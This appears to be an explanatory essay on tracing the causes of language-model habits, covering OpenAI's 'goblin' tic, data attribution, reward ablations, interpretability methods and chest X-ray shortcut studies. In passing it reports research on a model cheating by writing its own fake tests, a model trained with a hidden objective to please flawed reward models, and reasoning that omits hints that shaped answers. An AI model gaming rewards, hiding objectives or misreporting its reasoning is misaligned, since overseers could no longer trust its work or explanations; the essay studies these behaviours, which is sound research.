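One prompt in the study was the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. Training under that line alone also kept most goblin mentions to that prompt, where their rate was 61.9 percentage points higher than under other prompts. Training Qwen3-4B, one of the open models, under "You are a helpful assistant" spread the mentions widely, with a rate of 56.0% under that prompt and 39.4% under others.

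These results make the recycling step in OpenAI's loop more plausible. When goblin examples follow a general prompt in training, the habit spreads to other prompts. Once a model has learned the habit under a general prompt, more training under a special prompt raises the rate everywhere. The post doesn't report which prompts accompanied the creature words in OpenAI's SFT data, and these results suggest that detail matters a great deal.

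The results seem to fit less well with the idea that training under the Nerdy prompt was enough, but the conflict may be small. The rates of 63.8% and 0.4% differ by a factor of about 160, compared with a factor of 78 between ChatGPT's Nerdy and other responses. In the study, a habit that appears in one response out of 250 counts as contained, but in a product with millions of users it would look widespread.

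Zhao and colleagues attribute the pattern to a default persona that prompts share and training can alter. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved a model's internal activations from the default. Across 120 fine-tuned models, habits taught under prompts further from the default tended to stay more contained, with an average correlation of 0.72 in one model family and 0.59 in the other. When they brought a prompt's responses closer to the default before teaching the habit, the habit spread further in all nine conditions. This intervention is better evidence than the correlation because they changed the supposed cause.

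Their main goblin experiments used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), though, and every training answer contained the word. A reward that only makes a word more likely is a weaker intervention. In a separate experiment, they used reinforcement learning on programming tasks with flawed scoring, where a program could earn full reward by supplying its own fake test. After training under one programming prompt, the model cheated in 49.8% of responses under that prompt and in 42% to 55% under three others, including one that forbade cheating. So a behaviour rewarded under one prompt can spread to others, at least in a model with four billion parameters.

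OpenAI's theory also predicts that models trained entirely after the company removed the reward and filtered the data will use creature words less. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, reviewed evidence up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements of tics in the newest releases, from OpenAI or anyone else. A public count of "goblin" in each release's answers to a fixed set of questions would take little work to produce.

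### Searching the data and comparing checkpoints

The simplest general tool is to search the training data for a word, a phrase or passages that resemble an output. People still have to read the results. Wu and colleagues define a verbal tic as a recurring expression with little connection to what the context needs, and a word count can't measure that connection. OpenAI's search turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

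Searching the training data is better at weakening a theory than at proving one. If the SFT data had contained no more creatures than ordinary text does, that would have seriously weakened OpenAI's loop explanation. Finding them there doesn't show whether the model would have behaved the same without them. It has also been unclear for years why language models overuse words such as "delve" in scientific abstracts. According to Wu and colleagues, Juzek and Ward compared human and machine-written abstracts in 2024 and identified 21 such words. They considered preference training a plausible contributor, but their exploratory study with human participants did not settle the mechanism.

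Developers can also compare checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. If a habit appears between two checkpoints, training after the later one can't have caused it, which can rule out whole stages. OpenAI made this kind of comparison when it tracked goblin mentions with and without the Nerdy prompt.

The timing of a change can mislead, however, because a habit need not come from the examples that the model saw just before it appeared. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, discuss a result from Bayesian statistics about two solutions that fit the training data in different ways. With n examples, the theory favours the solution with the lower value of approximately

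n × ℓ + λ × log n

where ℓ is the solution's average loss (its penalty per example) and λ measures its complexity. Suppose that a simple solution has a loss 0.001 higher than a complex one, and a λ that is lower by 5. At 10,000 examples the simple solution pays an extra 10 for its errors and saves about 46 on complexity, so it wins. At 100,000 it pays 100 and saves about 58, so it loses. The favoured solution switches although the mix of data has stayed the same. The result concerns ideal Bayesian learning, and the step-by-step training of real networks may depart from it. It is still a good reason not to blame whatever the model read last.

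### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate what would happen if developers removed one training example, without retraining the model. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) lists Koh and Liang (2017) among the sources of this approach, which people call training-data attribution. Suppose that training has found the parameters θ̂ with the lowest average loss over n examples. Removing the example z changes a quantity f by approximately

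change in f ≈ (1/n) × ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

- f is whatever the researcher wants to explain, such as the log-probability of "goblin" after a certain question.
- L(z, θ̂) is the model's loss on the example z, and ∇L is its gradient, a list of how quickly that loss rises as each parameter rises.
- ∇f is the same kind of list for f. The raised T means that one multiplies it, entry by entry, with the list to its right and adds up the products.
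- H, the Hessian, is a table of how the slope of the average loss for each parameter changes as every parameter changes. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts a push on the parameters into the distance they would move before settling again.

A toy model with one parameter illustrates the formula. It predicts the same number θ for everyone, and its loss is half the squared error, so training sets θ to the average of the data. For nine zeros and one 10, θ̂ is 1, H is 1, and the gradient for the 10 is 1 − 10 = −9. If f is θ itself, the formula gives a change of −9/10 = −0.9 when the 10 is removed. The actual change is −1, because θ falls to 0, so the estimate is 10% too small.

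The error grows when people add up estimates for several examples. With eight zeros and two 10s, θ̂ is 2, and the formula gives −0.8 for each 10, or −1.6 for both. Removing both actually changes θ̂ by −2, so the estimate is now 20% too small. This weakness would matter for the goblins, because no single example among thousands is likely to make much difference, and researchers would want to know the combined effect of them all.

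The formula is also hard to apply to language models, because it assumes that training has reached a minimum and that H has an inverse. Developers usually stop training earlier, and as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues emphasise, many settings of a network's parameters can fit the training data equally well. The loss is flat along a path of equally good settings, so H has no inverse there. Researchers can add a small constant to make the inversion possible, but then the answer depends on the constant. Size is another problem, since the Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries, which would fill two million terabytes at two bytes each.

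*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* classifies the workarounds for these problems. Some methods approximate the Hessian, and some compress the gradients into shorter lists. Others add up the effects of examples on the model throughout training, which avoids the assumption that only the final parameters matter. All of these methods still measure the influence of examples. In the goblin case, the suspected cause was a reward, which shaped the responses that the model wrote. Developers may then have used those responses as training examples. An influence score for one of those examples would reveal little about where it came from.

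### Learning from many retrained models

A more direct approach is to train many models on random subsets of the data and see how their behaviour differs. Researchers can then fit a formula that predicts the behaviour from the contents of the subset:

f(S) ≈ b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here S is the subset, xᵢ is 1 if S includes example i and 0 if it doesn't, and the weight wᵢ estimates how much that example adds to the behaviour f. The number b is the estimate of f for a model that saw none of the examples. Researchers can test the weights by predicting f for subsets that they held out of the fitting.

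The simple sum can give wrong predictions when either of two sources is enough to produce the behaviour. Suppose a company has two batches of text that mention goblins. Training on either batch or both makes 2% of a model's responses mention goblins, and training on neither gives a rate of zero. If all four combinations are equally common, the best-fitting formula has b = 0.5% and gives each batch a weight of one percentage point. It predicts that deleting one batch from the full data would lower the rate from 2.5% to 1.5%, when the real rate would stay at 2%. Adding a term for the combination fixes this example, but the number of possible combinations grows very quickly with the number of batches.

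Cost is the other obstacle, since each subset requires a training run. A university group can train hundreds of small models, but training hundreds of copies of GPT-5.5 to study the goblin behaviour is impractical. Developers can reduce the cost by testing batches instead of single examples, and by repeating only the last stage of training from a shared checkpoint. Both methods limit the questions researchers can answer. For example, repeating only the last stage cannot find a cause in pretraining.

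### How well does attribution work on large language models?

Tests of data attribution on large language models in 2025 and 2026 measure different things, so no single figure sums up how accurate the methods are. Some tests measure how well a method predicts what happens when developers remove examples and retrain, while others measure whether it ranks the documents that support an answer above the rest. A method could do well on the second kind of test by finding a page that states a fact, even if the model learned the fact from a hundred other pages.

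*DataDignity* (2026) addresses part of this problem with a planted-truth test. The researchers further train existing chat models on invented encyclopedia articles, so the facts in them cannot come from anywhere else. They then ask the models questions about each article, and the attribution method must find the article behind each response among candidates that include deliberate decoys. It succeeds if any version of the right article appears near the top of its list. This is a fair test of whether a method can find a source, but it does not measure how much each version contributed. It also does not cover habits such as overusing "goblin", which have no single source.

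The benchmark in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* keeps the training procedure fixed and changes one property of the data at a time, which should help show why a method succeeds or fails. The tools are also getting easier to use now that *dattri-LLM* (2026) offers a shared software library for attribution at this scale. But *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) examines sources of error in methods that follow the course of training, so specialists are still working out when to trust these methods.

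Auditors have used training data alongside other evidence. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly, even when it knew the ratings were flawed, and challenged teams to discover this. Three teams succeeded. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that four took part. The auditing methods included analysing the training data, questioning the model and studying its internal activations, so the result is encouraging for audits as a whole but does not show how much the training data contributed.

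*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that attribution should be judged by whether it improves decisions about what to train on, and that its advantage over other methods is explaining why examples helped. Usefulness is a sensible test, since a wrong explanation should eventually lead to a bad choice of data. For a public theory, though, attribution is most useful for identifying training examples that may have caused a behaviour. If the list is short, a developer can feasibly test each example by retraining the model without it.

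### Removing the suspect and training again

An ablation of data or reward repeats the training with one thing left out. For the goblins, the most informative version would have four arms. Developers would train with and without the Nerdy reward, and in each case with and without the model's own creature responses in the SFT data. If the reward raises the rate of goblins outside the Nerdy prompt even when the data excludes those responses, the habit spreads directly. If the reward raises it only when the data includes them, the habit spreads through their reuse in training. If goblins are common in all four arms, OpenAI's theory is wrong about both the reward and the reuse.

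Each arm needs several runs, because the order of the examples and the random sampling of responses can by themselves strengthen or weaken a habit. A set of experiments on a related mechanism, in which a judge's unintended preference reaches a model only through scores, shows how much this matters.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small language models write lists of numbers or invented words. A judge scored each list. The judge was a copy of the model in training that the researchers had given a favourite animal, either with an instruction such as "You love elephants" or by fine-tuning. The lists could not contain the animals' names, and the model never saw anything the judge wrote. The researchers tested whether the model would still come to favour the judge's animal.

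The model wrote eight lists for each prompt, and the training procedure turned their scores into

advantage = (score − average score of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight

Training made lists with a positive advantage more probable and lists with a negative advantage less probable. Dividing by the standard deviation means tiny differences can count as much as large ones. If six lists score 5.00 and two score 5.01, the two get an advantage of about +1.7 and the rest about −0.6, the same as if the two had scored 6.00. OpenAI doesn't name its training method in its post, but under this one, a reward that slightly favoured goblins could have a strong effect wherever responses were otherwise equally good.

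Kim and Choi trained models in pairs to separate the effect of the judge's preference from everything else that training changes. Both models in a pair started from the same parameters, but their judges preferred different animals, such as elephants and tigers. The researchers measured the log-probability of "elephant" minus that of "tiger" in answers to 40 questions about preferences, before and after 80 steps of training. The transfer, S, is half the difference between the two models' changes in this measure, so the change that both runs share cancels out. If the measure rises by 0.10 under the elephant judge and by 0.03 under the tiger judge, S is 0.035. Without the pairing, the effect would have been easy to miss, because the shared change varied 1.4 to 8.5 times as much as the part due to the animal.

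They ran 48 versions of the experiment, combining two models, two ways of giving the judge its preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. Two versions failed a check on whether the model could write valid lists. In 17 of the other 46, the preference moved towards the judge's animal by more than chance would explain, after correcting for the number of versions tested. The other 29 could still have had an effect that the test missed, since some had only eight pairs of runs. The effects were small. An S of 0.035 means the relative probability of the two names differed by about 7% between the paired models.

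The reward ablation is the strongest part of the study. In two versions, both with sloths and lemurs, the researchers scored every list with both judges and split the score in two:

reward = c + α × s

The term c is the average of the two judges' scores, and s is half the difference between them, so s contains only the part of the score that depends on the animal. When α is 1, the model receives its own judge's full score, and when α is 0, both models in a pair receive the same reward. Setting α to 0 lowered S by 0.107 in one version (p = 0.023) and by 0.084 in the other (p = 0.031). This removed the transfer, although the models changed as much overall as before. Each comparison uses eight pairs of runs, and the p-values are modest. But the experiment removes one component of training and leaves the rest in place, and OpenAI has published no evidence from an experiment of this kind.

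Two further results limit what we can conclude about commercial systems. When the judge came from a different family of models, or was a larger model with eight billion parameters, Kim and Choi could not establish transfer in any version. The judge's preference still affected its scores, but it gave higher scores to different lists, which did not push the model towards the animal. The change also rarely appeared in the model's answers. In 12 versions where the researchers sampled answers, the choice of animal shifted in two, and even those shifts are doubtful after correcting for the number of tests (q = 0.28, where they required less than 0.10).

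They also tried judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, with 40 pairs of runs for each of 12 versions. By the last step, the models' preference had moved detectably in six versions, towards what the judge favoured in four and away from it in two. Measurements taken before training helped to predict the outcome, since the three versions in which the judge's scores agreed least with the model's own tendencies showed no transfer at any step. The models' probabilities implied that their answers shifted by at most about one percentage point.

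No such hidden channel is needed to explain the goblins, because the word itself appeared in the responses that earned high scores. This makes a direct effect of the reward more plausible and easier to test. OpenAI could score each response twice, once as written and once with the creatures replaced by ordinary nouns, then train one model on the first set of scores and an otherwise identical model on the second. The difference in how often the two models mention goblins would show how much the reward contributed.

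## What can interpretability methods show, and where do they mislead?

Retraining a model can show that a reward or a batch of data caused a habit, but not what the trained model now computes. Anyone who wants to repair the model needs to know this, since deleting the asthma entry, for example, does not help if the network infers asthma from other entries. Interpretability methods help answer such questions by producing heat maps, scores, lists of internal features and diagrams of connections. These outputs are evidence for or against a theory. To turn a heat map over an X-ray into a theory, somebody has to add a cause, a scope and a prediction.

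### Three levels of causal question

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims about language models into three levels, using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest level, association, covers whether A and B tend to occur together. The next, intervention, covers whether changing A changes B. The highest, counterfactual, covers whether B would have been different in one particular case if A had been different. Evidence from one level does not establish a claim at a higher one.

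Their running example is a chatbot's refusal of harmful requests. Between its input and its output, a network computes long lists of numbers called activations, layer by layer. If h stands for the activations at one layer, the first two questions are whether

association: p(refusal | h) differs from p(refusal)

intervention: p(refusal | do(h := h′)) differs from p(refusal)

The "do" means that researchers force h to the value h′ and let the rest of the network run as usual. Suppose a model refuses 50% of test prompts, but 90% of those where one activation is high, so the activation is associated with refusal. If researchers force it high on every prompt and the model still refuses 50%, the activation has no overall effect on the refusal rate in that test. Perhaps an earlier layer detects the topic of weapons, which raises the activation and separately leads to refusals.

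The counterfactual question is about a single prompt. For example, when a model has complied with a jailbreak (a request worded to get past its refusals), what change to its activations would have made it refuse?

Joshi and colleagues think that interpretability research rarely reaches the level of counterfactuals, because these require a model of what would have stayed the same. This seems too strict for questions about single activations. Researchers can rerun a prompt with the same random choices, change one activation and read the new output, whereas doctors cannot treat the same patient again under identical conditions. Questions about concepts are harder. To find out what would have happened if the model had recognised a request as harmful, researchers must first decide which activations amount to recognising harm. Joshi and colleagues say it is an open problem to determine when ordinary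 interventions on a network also answer counterfactual questions.

### Methods that observe

Feature attribution gives each part of an input, such as a pixel or an entry in a patient's record, a score for its contribution to the output. The simplest score is the gradient, meaning how quickly the output changes as that part changes slightly. Other methods compare the input x with a baseline x′, such as a black image or an average patient. One of the most popular, Integrated Gradients, moves in small steps from the baseline to the input:

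score of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average gradient for feature i along the way

Another method, SHAP, replaces baseline values with real ones, one feature at a time, and averages each feature's effect over the possible orders.

The gradient correctly gives the effect of a very small change to the input, so Joshi and colleagues go a little too far in classing all attribution as associational. But a heat map for one X-ray doesn't show how the model treats other X-rays, and SHAP can divide credit arbitrarily among features that tend to occur together. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It proposes scoring whole groups instead, so asthma and wheezing, for example, would share one score.

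A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the activations at one layer of a network to predict something about the input. To look for sentiment, they collect the activations for many reviews and fit a weight to each activation, so that the weighted sum separates positive reviews from negative ones. If the probe is right on 92% of new reviews, information about sentiment is present at that layer. The network may not use that information, because a probe can succeed by picking up a by-product of some other computation. Several probes with the same accuracy may also rely on different combinations of activations.

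Sparse autoencoders look for concepts that nobody has named in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations a as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

where â is the version of the activations rebuilt from the features, and λ sets how strongly training discourages the use of many features. Researchers then look at the texts where a feature is active and give it a name, often with the help of a language model.

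The formula rewards short descriptions, which may not match people's concepts. Suppose that honesty and formality are two directions in the activations, at right angles and each of length 1, and that in the training text they always appear together with strength 1. Two separate features would incur a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 (times λ). A single merged feature would rebuild the activations equally well with a strength of only √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favors the merged feature, and a researcher who looks only at examples of honesty might label it "honesty". That label would fail on informal but honest text. Joshi and colleagues point out that two concepts cannot be separated using data in which they never vary independently. The remedy is to include text in which one changes without the other.

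### Methods that change the network

Researchers can find out whether a network uses an activation by changing it and checking whether the output changes. In ablation, they remove a component, such as by setting its output to zero. In activation patching, they copy activations from one run into another. For example, a model given "The Eiffel Tower is in" continues with "Paris". If researchers replace the activations at one layer with those from "The Colosseum is in" and the answer becomes "Rome", that layer carries something that affects the answer to this prompt. In steering, they add a fixed direction to the activations, such as one that makes refusals more common.

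Circuit discovery repeats these experiments on many components to find a small set, called a circuit, that accounts for a behaviour. Finding one circuit does not show that it is the only one. Suppose that a model refuses whenever component A or component B is active, and that harmful prompts activate both. Ablating A changes nothing, because B still triggers the refusal, so A might wrongly look irrelevant. Copying A's activity into a run on a harmless prompt produces a refusal, so A might wrongly look like the only mechanism. A developer who drew the second conclusion might disable A and expect refusals to stop. Joshi and colleagues repeat advice to test in both directions, by removing a component where the behaviour occurs and restoring it where the behaviour is missing. In this example, only ablating A and B together would reveal the backup.

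Interventions that succeed in testing can also fail on new inputs. Joshi and colleagues cite findings that edits to a model's stored facts revert when someone rephrases the question, and that steering becomes badly calibrated on unfamiliar inputs. An experiment on 200 prompts supports claims only about similar prompts, and a public theory should state that limit.

The most detailed public work on a commercial model, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025), combines several of these methods to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered individual prompts. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features related to Texas before it answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features related to California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model identified the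 state first, at least for this prompt. But the researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### A model's own explanations

The easiest method is to ask the model how it reached its answer, which requires no access to the weights. But training rewarded the model for explanations that sound right to people. Lindsey and colleagues found a clear mismatch between Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation and its computation when it added 36 and 59. One path in the network approximated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

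Users can test a stated reason by changing the input. Chen, Benton and colleagues did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. The reasoning usually left out a hint that had affected the answer, but such explanations are still useful for deciding what to test. If a chatbot attributes its advice to the patient's age, a nurse can change the age and ask again.

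### An audit of causal language

Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of how often interpretability papers use stronger causal language than their evidence supports. For 186 claims from 50 papers published between 2021 and 2026, they compared the level that the method could establish with the level that the wording suggested. Of the 185 claims they could score, 99 (53.5%) were worded at a higher level than the method could establish. For 23 of these, the gap was two levels, as when a paper used a probe and concluded that the model "encodes" something.

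The result depends heavily on how Joshi and colleagues classified verbs. Their codebook puts "encodes", "represents" and "computes" at the counterfactual level, along with "the circuit", because "the" implies there is only one. They acknowledge that many researchers use "encodes" loosely, to mean that a probe can find the information. When they stopped counting 12 claims whose gap came only from such conventions, the share fell to 47%. They also scored "may encode" the same as "encodes", though they noted an explicit hedge in only three of the 99 claims.

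Claude Opus 4.5 extracted and classified the claims, and seven language models then classified them again. The seven agreed only moderately on the level of the wording, scoring 0.56 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People reviewed the classification rules and about 25 calibration claims. A check of 43 claims against the original papers found nothing to correct in 84% of them. The 50 papers were not a random sample either, so the percentage found across them is a rough indication of a common habit.

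The practical lesson of the audit is to check what experiment was run before accepting the verb used to describe its result. If researchers report that a model "represents" a patient's race, a hospital should ask whether they only detected race in the activations or also intervened and saw the risk scores change. The audit does not show that the findings in these papers are false.

### What chest X-rays showed

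Studies of X-ray classifiers show how several kinds of evidence can combine into a theory. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Of the images from Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2% had a pneumonia label, while only 1.2% did at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in Indiana.

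A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On images from Indiana, the network's AUC was 0.815. It was 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. The high combined AUC came partly from telling the hospitals apart. A rule that ignored the images and ranked patients only by hospital would have had an AUC of 0.861.

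Other networks could identify an image's hospital almost perfectly, but this is only an association, since the pneumonia network might not have used the information. Zech and colleagues therefore intervened on the training data. They built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. Three of the five show the pattern:

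| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better predictor of the disease, the network did better on familiar hospitals but seemed to do worse elsewhere. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia. But the experiment is much stronger evidence than the association, because it changed the suspected cause in the training data.

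During the pandemic, many groups trained COVID-19 detectors on data with an even worse version of this flaw, in which all the positive images came from one source and all the negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such detectors to find out what they had learned. They took the positive images from a collection of 408 X-rays from scientific papers and websites, and the negative images from the NIH's collection of 112,120. When tested on X-rays from Valencia, Spain, the detectors lost half of their predictive performance.

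This loss suggested a shortcut but did not identify it. DeGrave and colleagues looked for it in three ways:

- Heat maps from a version of Integrated Gradients sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also highlighted the "left" and "right" markers that hospitals put on X-rays, along with arrows, the corners of images and the diaphragm.
- Image generators learned to make negative X-rays look positive and the reverse. They altered the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed markers and changed the edges of the images. The altered images reliably fooled the detectors.
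- Edits by hand changed one thing at a time. When the researchers exchanged the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image and fell by 5.63 for the positive one.

A rise of 13.85 multiplies the odds by about a million. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the negative image's score as much as the marker did, and none lowered the positive image's score as much. The shoulders tended to appear at the top of positive images, and moving them there in a negative image also raised its score, by 6.57.

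These three kinds of evidence have different weaknesses. The heat maps only suggested where to look. The generators learned the differences between two sets of images, whether or not the detectors used those differences, and they changed many things at once. Swapping the markers isolated one cause, but the published figures come from a single pair of X-rays.

DeGrave and colleagues also tested rival explanations for the failure in Valencia. Simpler networks did no better, so excessive complexity was probably not to blame. They also considered that X-rays in scientific papers might show unusually obvious disease, while many patients in Valencia had a positive laboratory test and normal-looking lungs. The gap remained when they counted only patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

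Together, these results support the theory that networks trained on positive and negative X-rays from different sources learn to recognise the source, and so will misjudge patients wherever signs of the source no longer correlate with the disease. This theory includes a cause, a scope and a prediction. DeGrave and colleagues also conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of illness, which is plausible, but they did not measure how much each shortcut contributed.

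The theory covers networks built using a published method, because the original groups seldom shared their trained models, as DeGrave explained in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The Allen School (2021), the computer science school where the team worked, reported evidence that several hospitals had installed COVID-Net, one of the faulty models. It was unclear whether they used it on patients or only for research.

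### Why attribution scores cannot answer "what if"

DeGrave and colleagues chose their attribution method partly for its mathematical guarantee that important pixels would get importance and unimportant ones would not. That guarantee fails in general for important pixels, though a pixel with no effect anywhere does get a score of zero. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can do no better than guessing when used to infer how a model responds to a change in one feature.

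The class consists of methods with two properties. A method is complete if the scores for an input add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model just adds up a separate curve for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own curve. Both properties sound desirable. For such an additive model, they imply that

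score of feature j = fⱼ(xⱼ) − average of fⱼ over the baseline

where fⱼ is the curve for feature j. The score compares two heights of the curve and contains nothing about its slope at the patient's own value. In an invented example, three models add the following amounts to a patient's risk score depending on body temperature. The baseline is 37 °C and the patient has a temperature of 40 °C.

| Model | 37 °C | 39 °C | 40 °C | 41 °C | Attribution at 40 °C |
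|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.3 | 2 | 2.7 | +2 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | +2 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Temperature has the same score in models A and B, but one more degree raises the risk in A and lowers it in B. In model C, temperature has a score of zero, although the risk changes by one point per degree.

Suppose a user sees +2 and decides with probability h that the model behaves like B. The user is right with probability 1 − h if the model is A and h if it is B. These probabilities always add up to 1, as they would if the user tossed a coin. Bilodeau and colleagues extend this result to any class of models flexible enough to bend near the patient's value and compensate elsewhere, which includes ordinary neural networks.

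The theorem covers the worst case, which may rarely occur in real models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested the methods on eight standard datasets, including tables and images, and found failures there too. The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient for very small changes to the input, because the gradient measures the slope directly.

Their remedy is to enter 41 °C into the model and read the output. Each question takes one extra run, but the number of runs grows quickly for combinations of features, and some combinations describe patients who could not exist. The marker exchange in the COVID-19 study was a test of this kind, so the theorem does not undermine its result, whereas the heat maps are only suggestive.

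### Shortcuts nobody suspects

To test a model on an altered input, someone must first think of the alteration. DeGrave and colleagues knew that earlier classifiers had learned from text on X-rays, and anybody can see a marker once a heat map highlights it. Other shortcuts are harder to notice. Zech and colleagues found that a network could distinguish Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays from those of its wards without error. They learned only later that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, one of which stored its images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a pneumonia detector could have relied on the difference between scanners.

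A heat map is poorly suited to revealing a shortcut that isn't confined to one part of the image. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 regions per image, on average, were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. A heat map for such a network might highlight the lungs because they also contain features specific to the scanner, and a doctor would find that reassuring.

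In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted shortcuts in image datasets and confirmed that models trained on the data relied on them. They then tested three kinds of explanation: feature attribution, scores for human-named concepts, and rankings of influential training examples. These were ineffective at revealing shortcuts the user did not already know about, especially inconspicuous ones such as a blurred background. Feature attribution also sometimes highlighted a planted feature in models that did not rely on it. Heat maps that show no shortcuts are therefore weak evidence that a model has none.

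Specialised detectors can search for a specified shortcut without relying on a person to notice it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that try to separate COVID-19 patients from others using a single property, such as sharpness. If they do better than chance, the dataset contains that shortcut. The networks found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset compiled by computer scientists, but found neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This result rules out only those two shortcuts in the three curated datasets.

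Testing at another hospital can catch a shortcut that nobody has listed, provided that the shortcut fails there, but some shortcuts work across hospitals. Zech and colleagues mention chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A network may learn to recognise the tube, pass every test on X-rays of treated patients, and miss a collapsed lung in an emergency department where nobody has inserted a tube yet. As with asthma, someone who knows when doctors treat patients can spot the danger.

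### Is it enough that a method works?

Given these limits, some researchers judge methods by what people achieve with them. According to Joshi and colleagues, Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should choose measurable tasks that would advance a larger goal if solved, and judge progress by results on those tasks. Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position*, hold that an explanation method is good if it brings a measurable benefit, which may differ between a patient, a radiologist and a developer. They are most interested in developers who use explanations to find faults. They also warn against marking down a method because its heat map misses the tumour that an expert has outlined, since the map may accurately reflect a model that is wrong.

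This view has had successes. Joshi and colleagues themselves cite work in which concepts extracted from a chess program improved grandmasters' play. It hardly matters to a coach whether the program represents those concepts in exactly that form.

Joshi and colleagues object that success on a task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other explanations that would do equally well on the task and fail later. For example, they note that probes built on sparse autoencoder features did well in tests and then failed on different kinds of data. They compare the problem to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same until somebody brings a magnet. Evidence narrows the explanations to a group that the tests so far cannot distinguish, and researchers should report that group.

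The disagreement depends on how closely future use will resemble the test. A company that monitors its own chatbot can check a probe every week and replace it when it fails, so it may not need to know why the probe works. Readers of a public theory will apply it to untested cases, so they have more need for a causal claim that rules out alternative explanations. But mathematical guarantees don't remove the need for testing. The guarantees that Joshi and colleagues favour depend on assumptions about how concepts vary in the data. The researchers also acknowledge that even a uniquely identified feature might play no part in the model's computation, so an intervention is needed to test whether it does.

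The results on recent commercial models are useful but still fairly narrow. The teams in the auditing game described earlier did not rely on internal activations alone. In 2026, Kramár and colleagues reported using simple probes to monitor a system in production. Joshi and colleagues single out that paper for its careful wording. They note that it describes the probes as promising, reports where they failed to generalise, and makes no claim about what the model "represents".

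## What evidence shows that a theory is correct?

A theory of a model can be wrong because it covers only the cases it was built from, names the wrong cause, or came from a method that would have produced a similar result on any network. The tests for these errors, roughly from weakest to strongest, are fit to known cases, held-out prediction, intervention, null controls, planted-truth tests and replication by other people. A theory that passes a stronger test still needs the weaker ones, since each test can miss an error that another would catch.

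### Fit to known cases

A theory should at least agree with what people already know about the model. Checking this catches obvious mistakes, but it misses any error that doesn't affect the known cases.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that translates English into Spanish. Spanish marks gender, so the model has to choose a masculine or feminine form for "the doctor" even when the English sentence doesn't indicate the doctor's gender. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and that researchers find a neuron (a single unit of the network) that makes the model choose the masculine form. The neuron might detect doctors, which would mean the model is biased, or it might detect men, which would mean it isn't. Both theories fit every sentence in the training data.

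### Held-out prediction

A held-out prediction is a claim about what the model will do, made before anyone examines the cases that test it. Testing such predictions exposes theories patched to fit old cases, because the patches rarely help with new ones. But the new cases must be ones that rival theories disagree about. For the translation model, a thousand unseen sentences about male doctors would be useless, but a few about female doctors and male nurses could decide between the theories.

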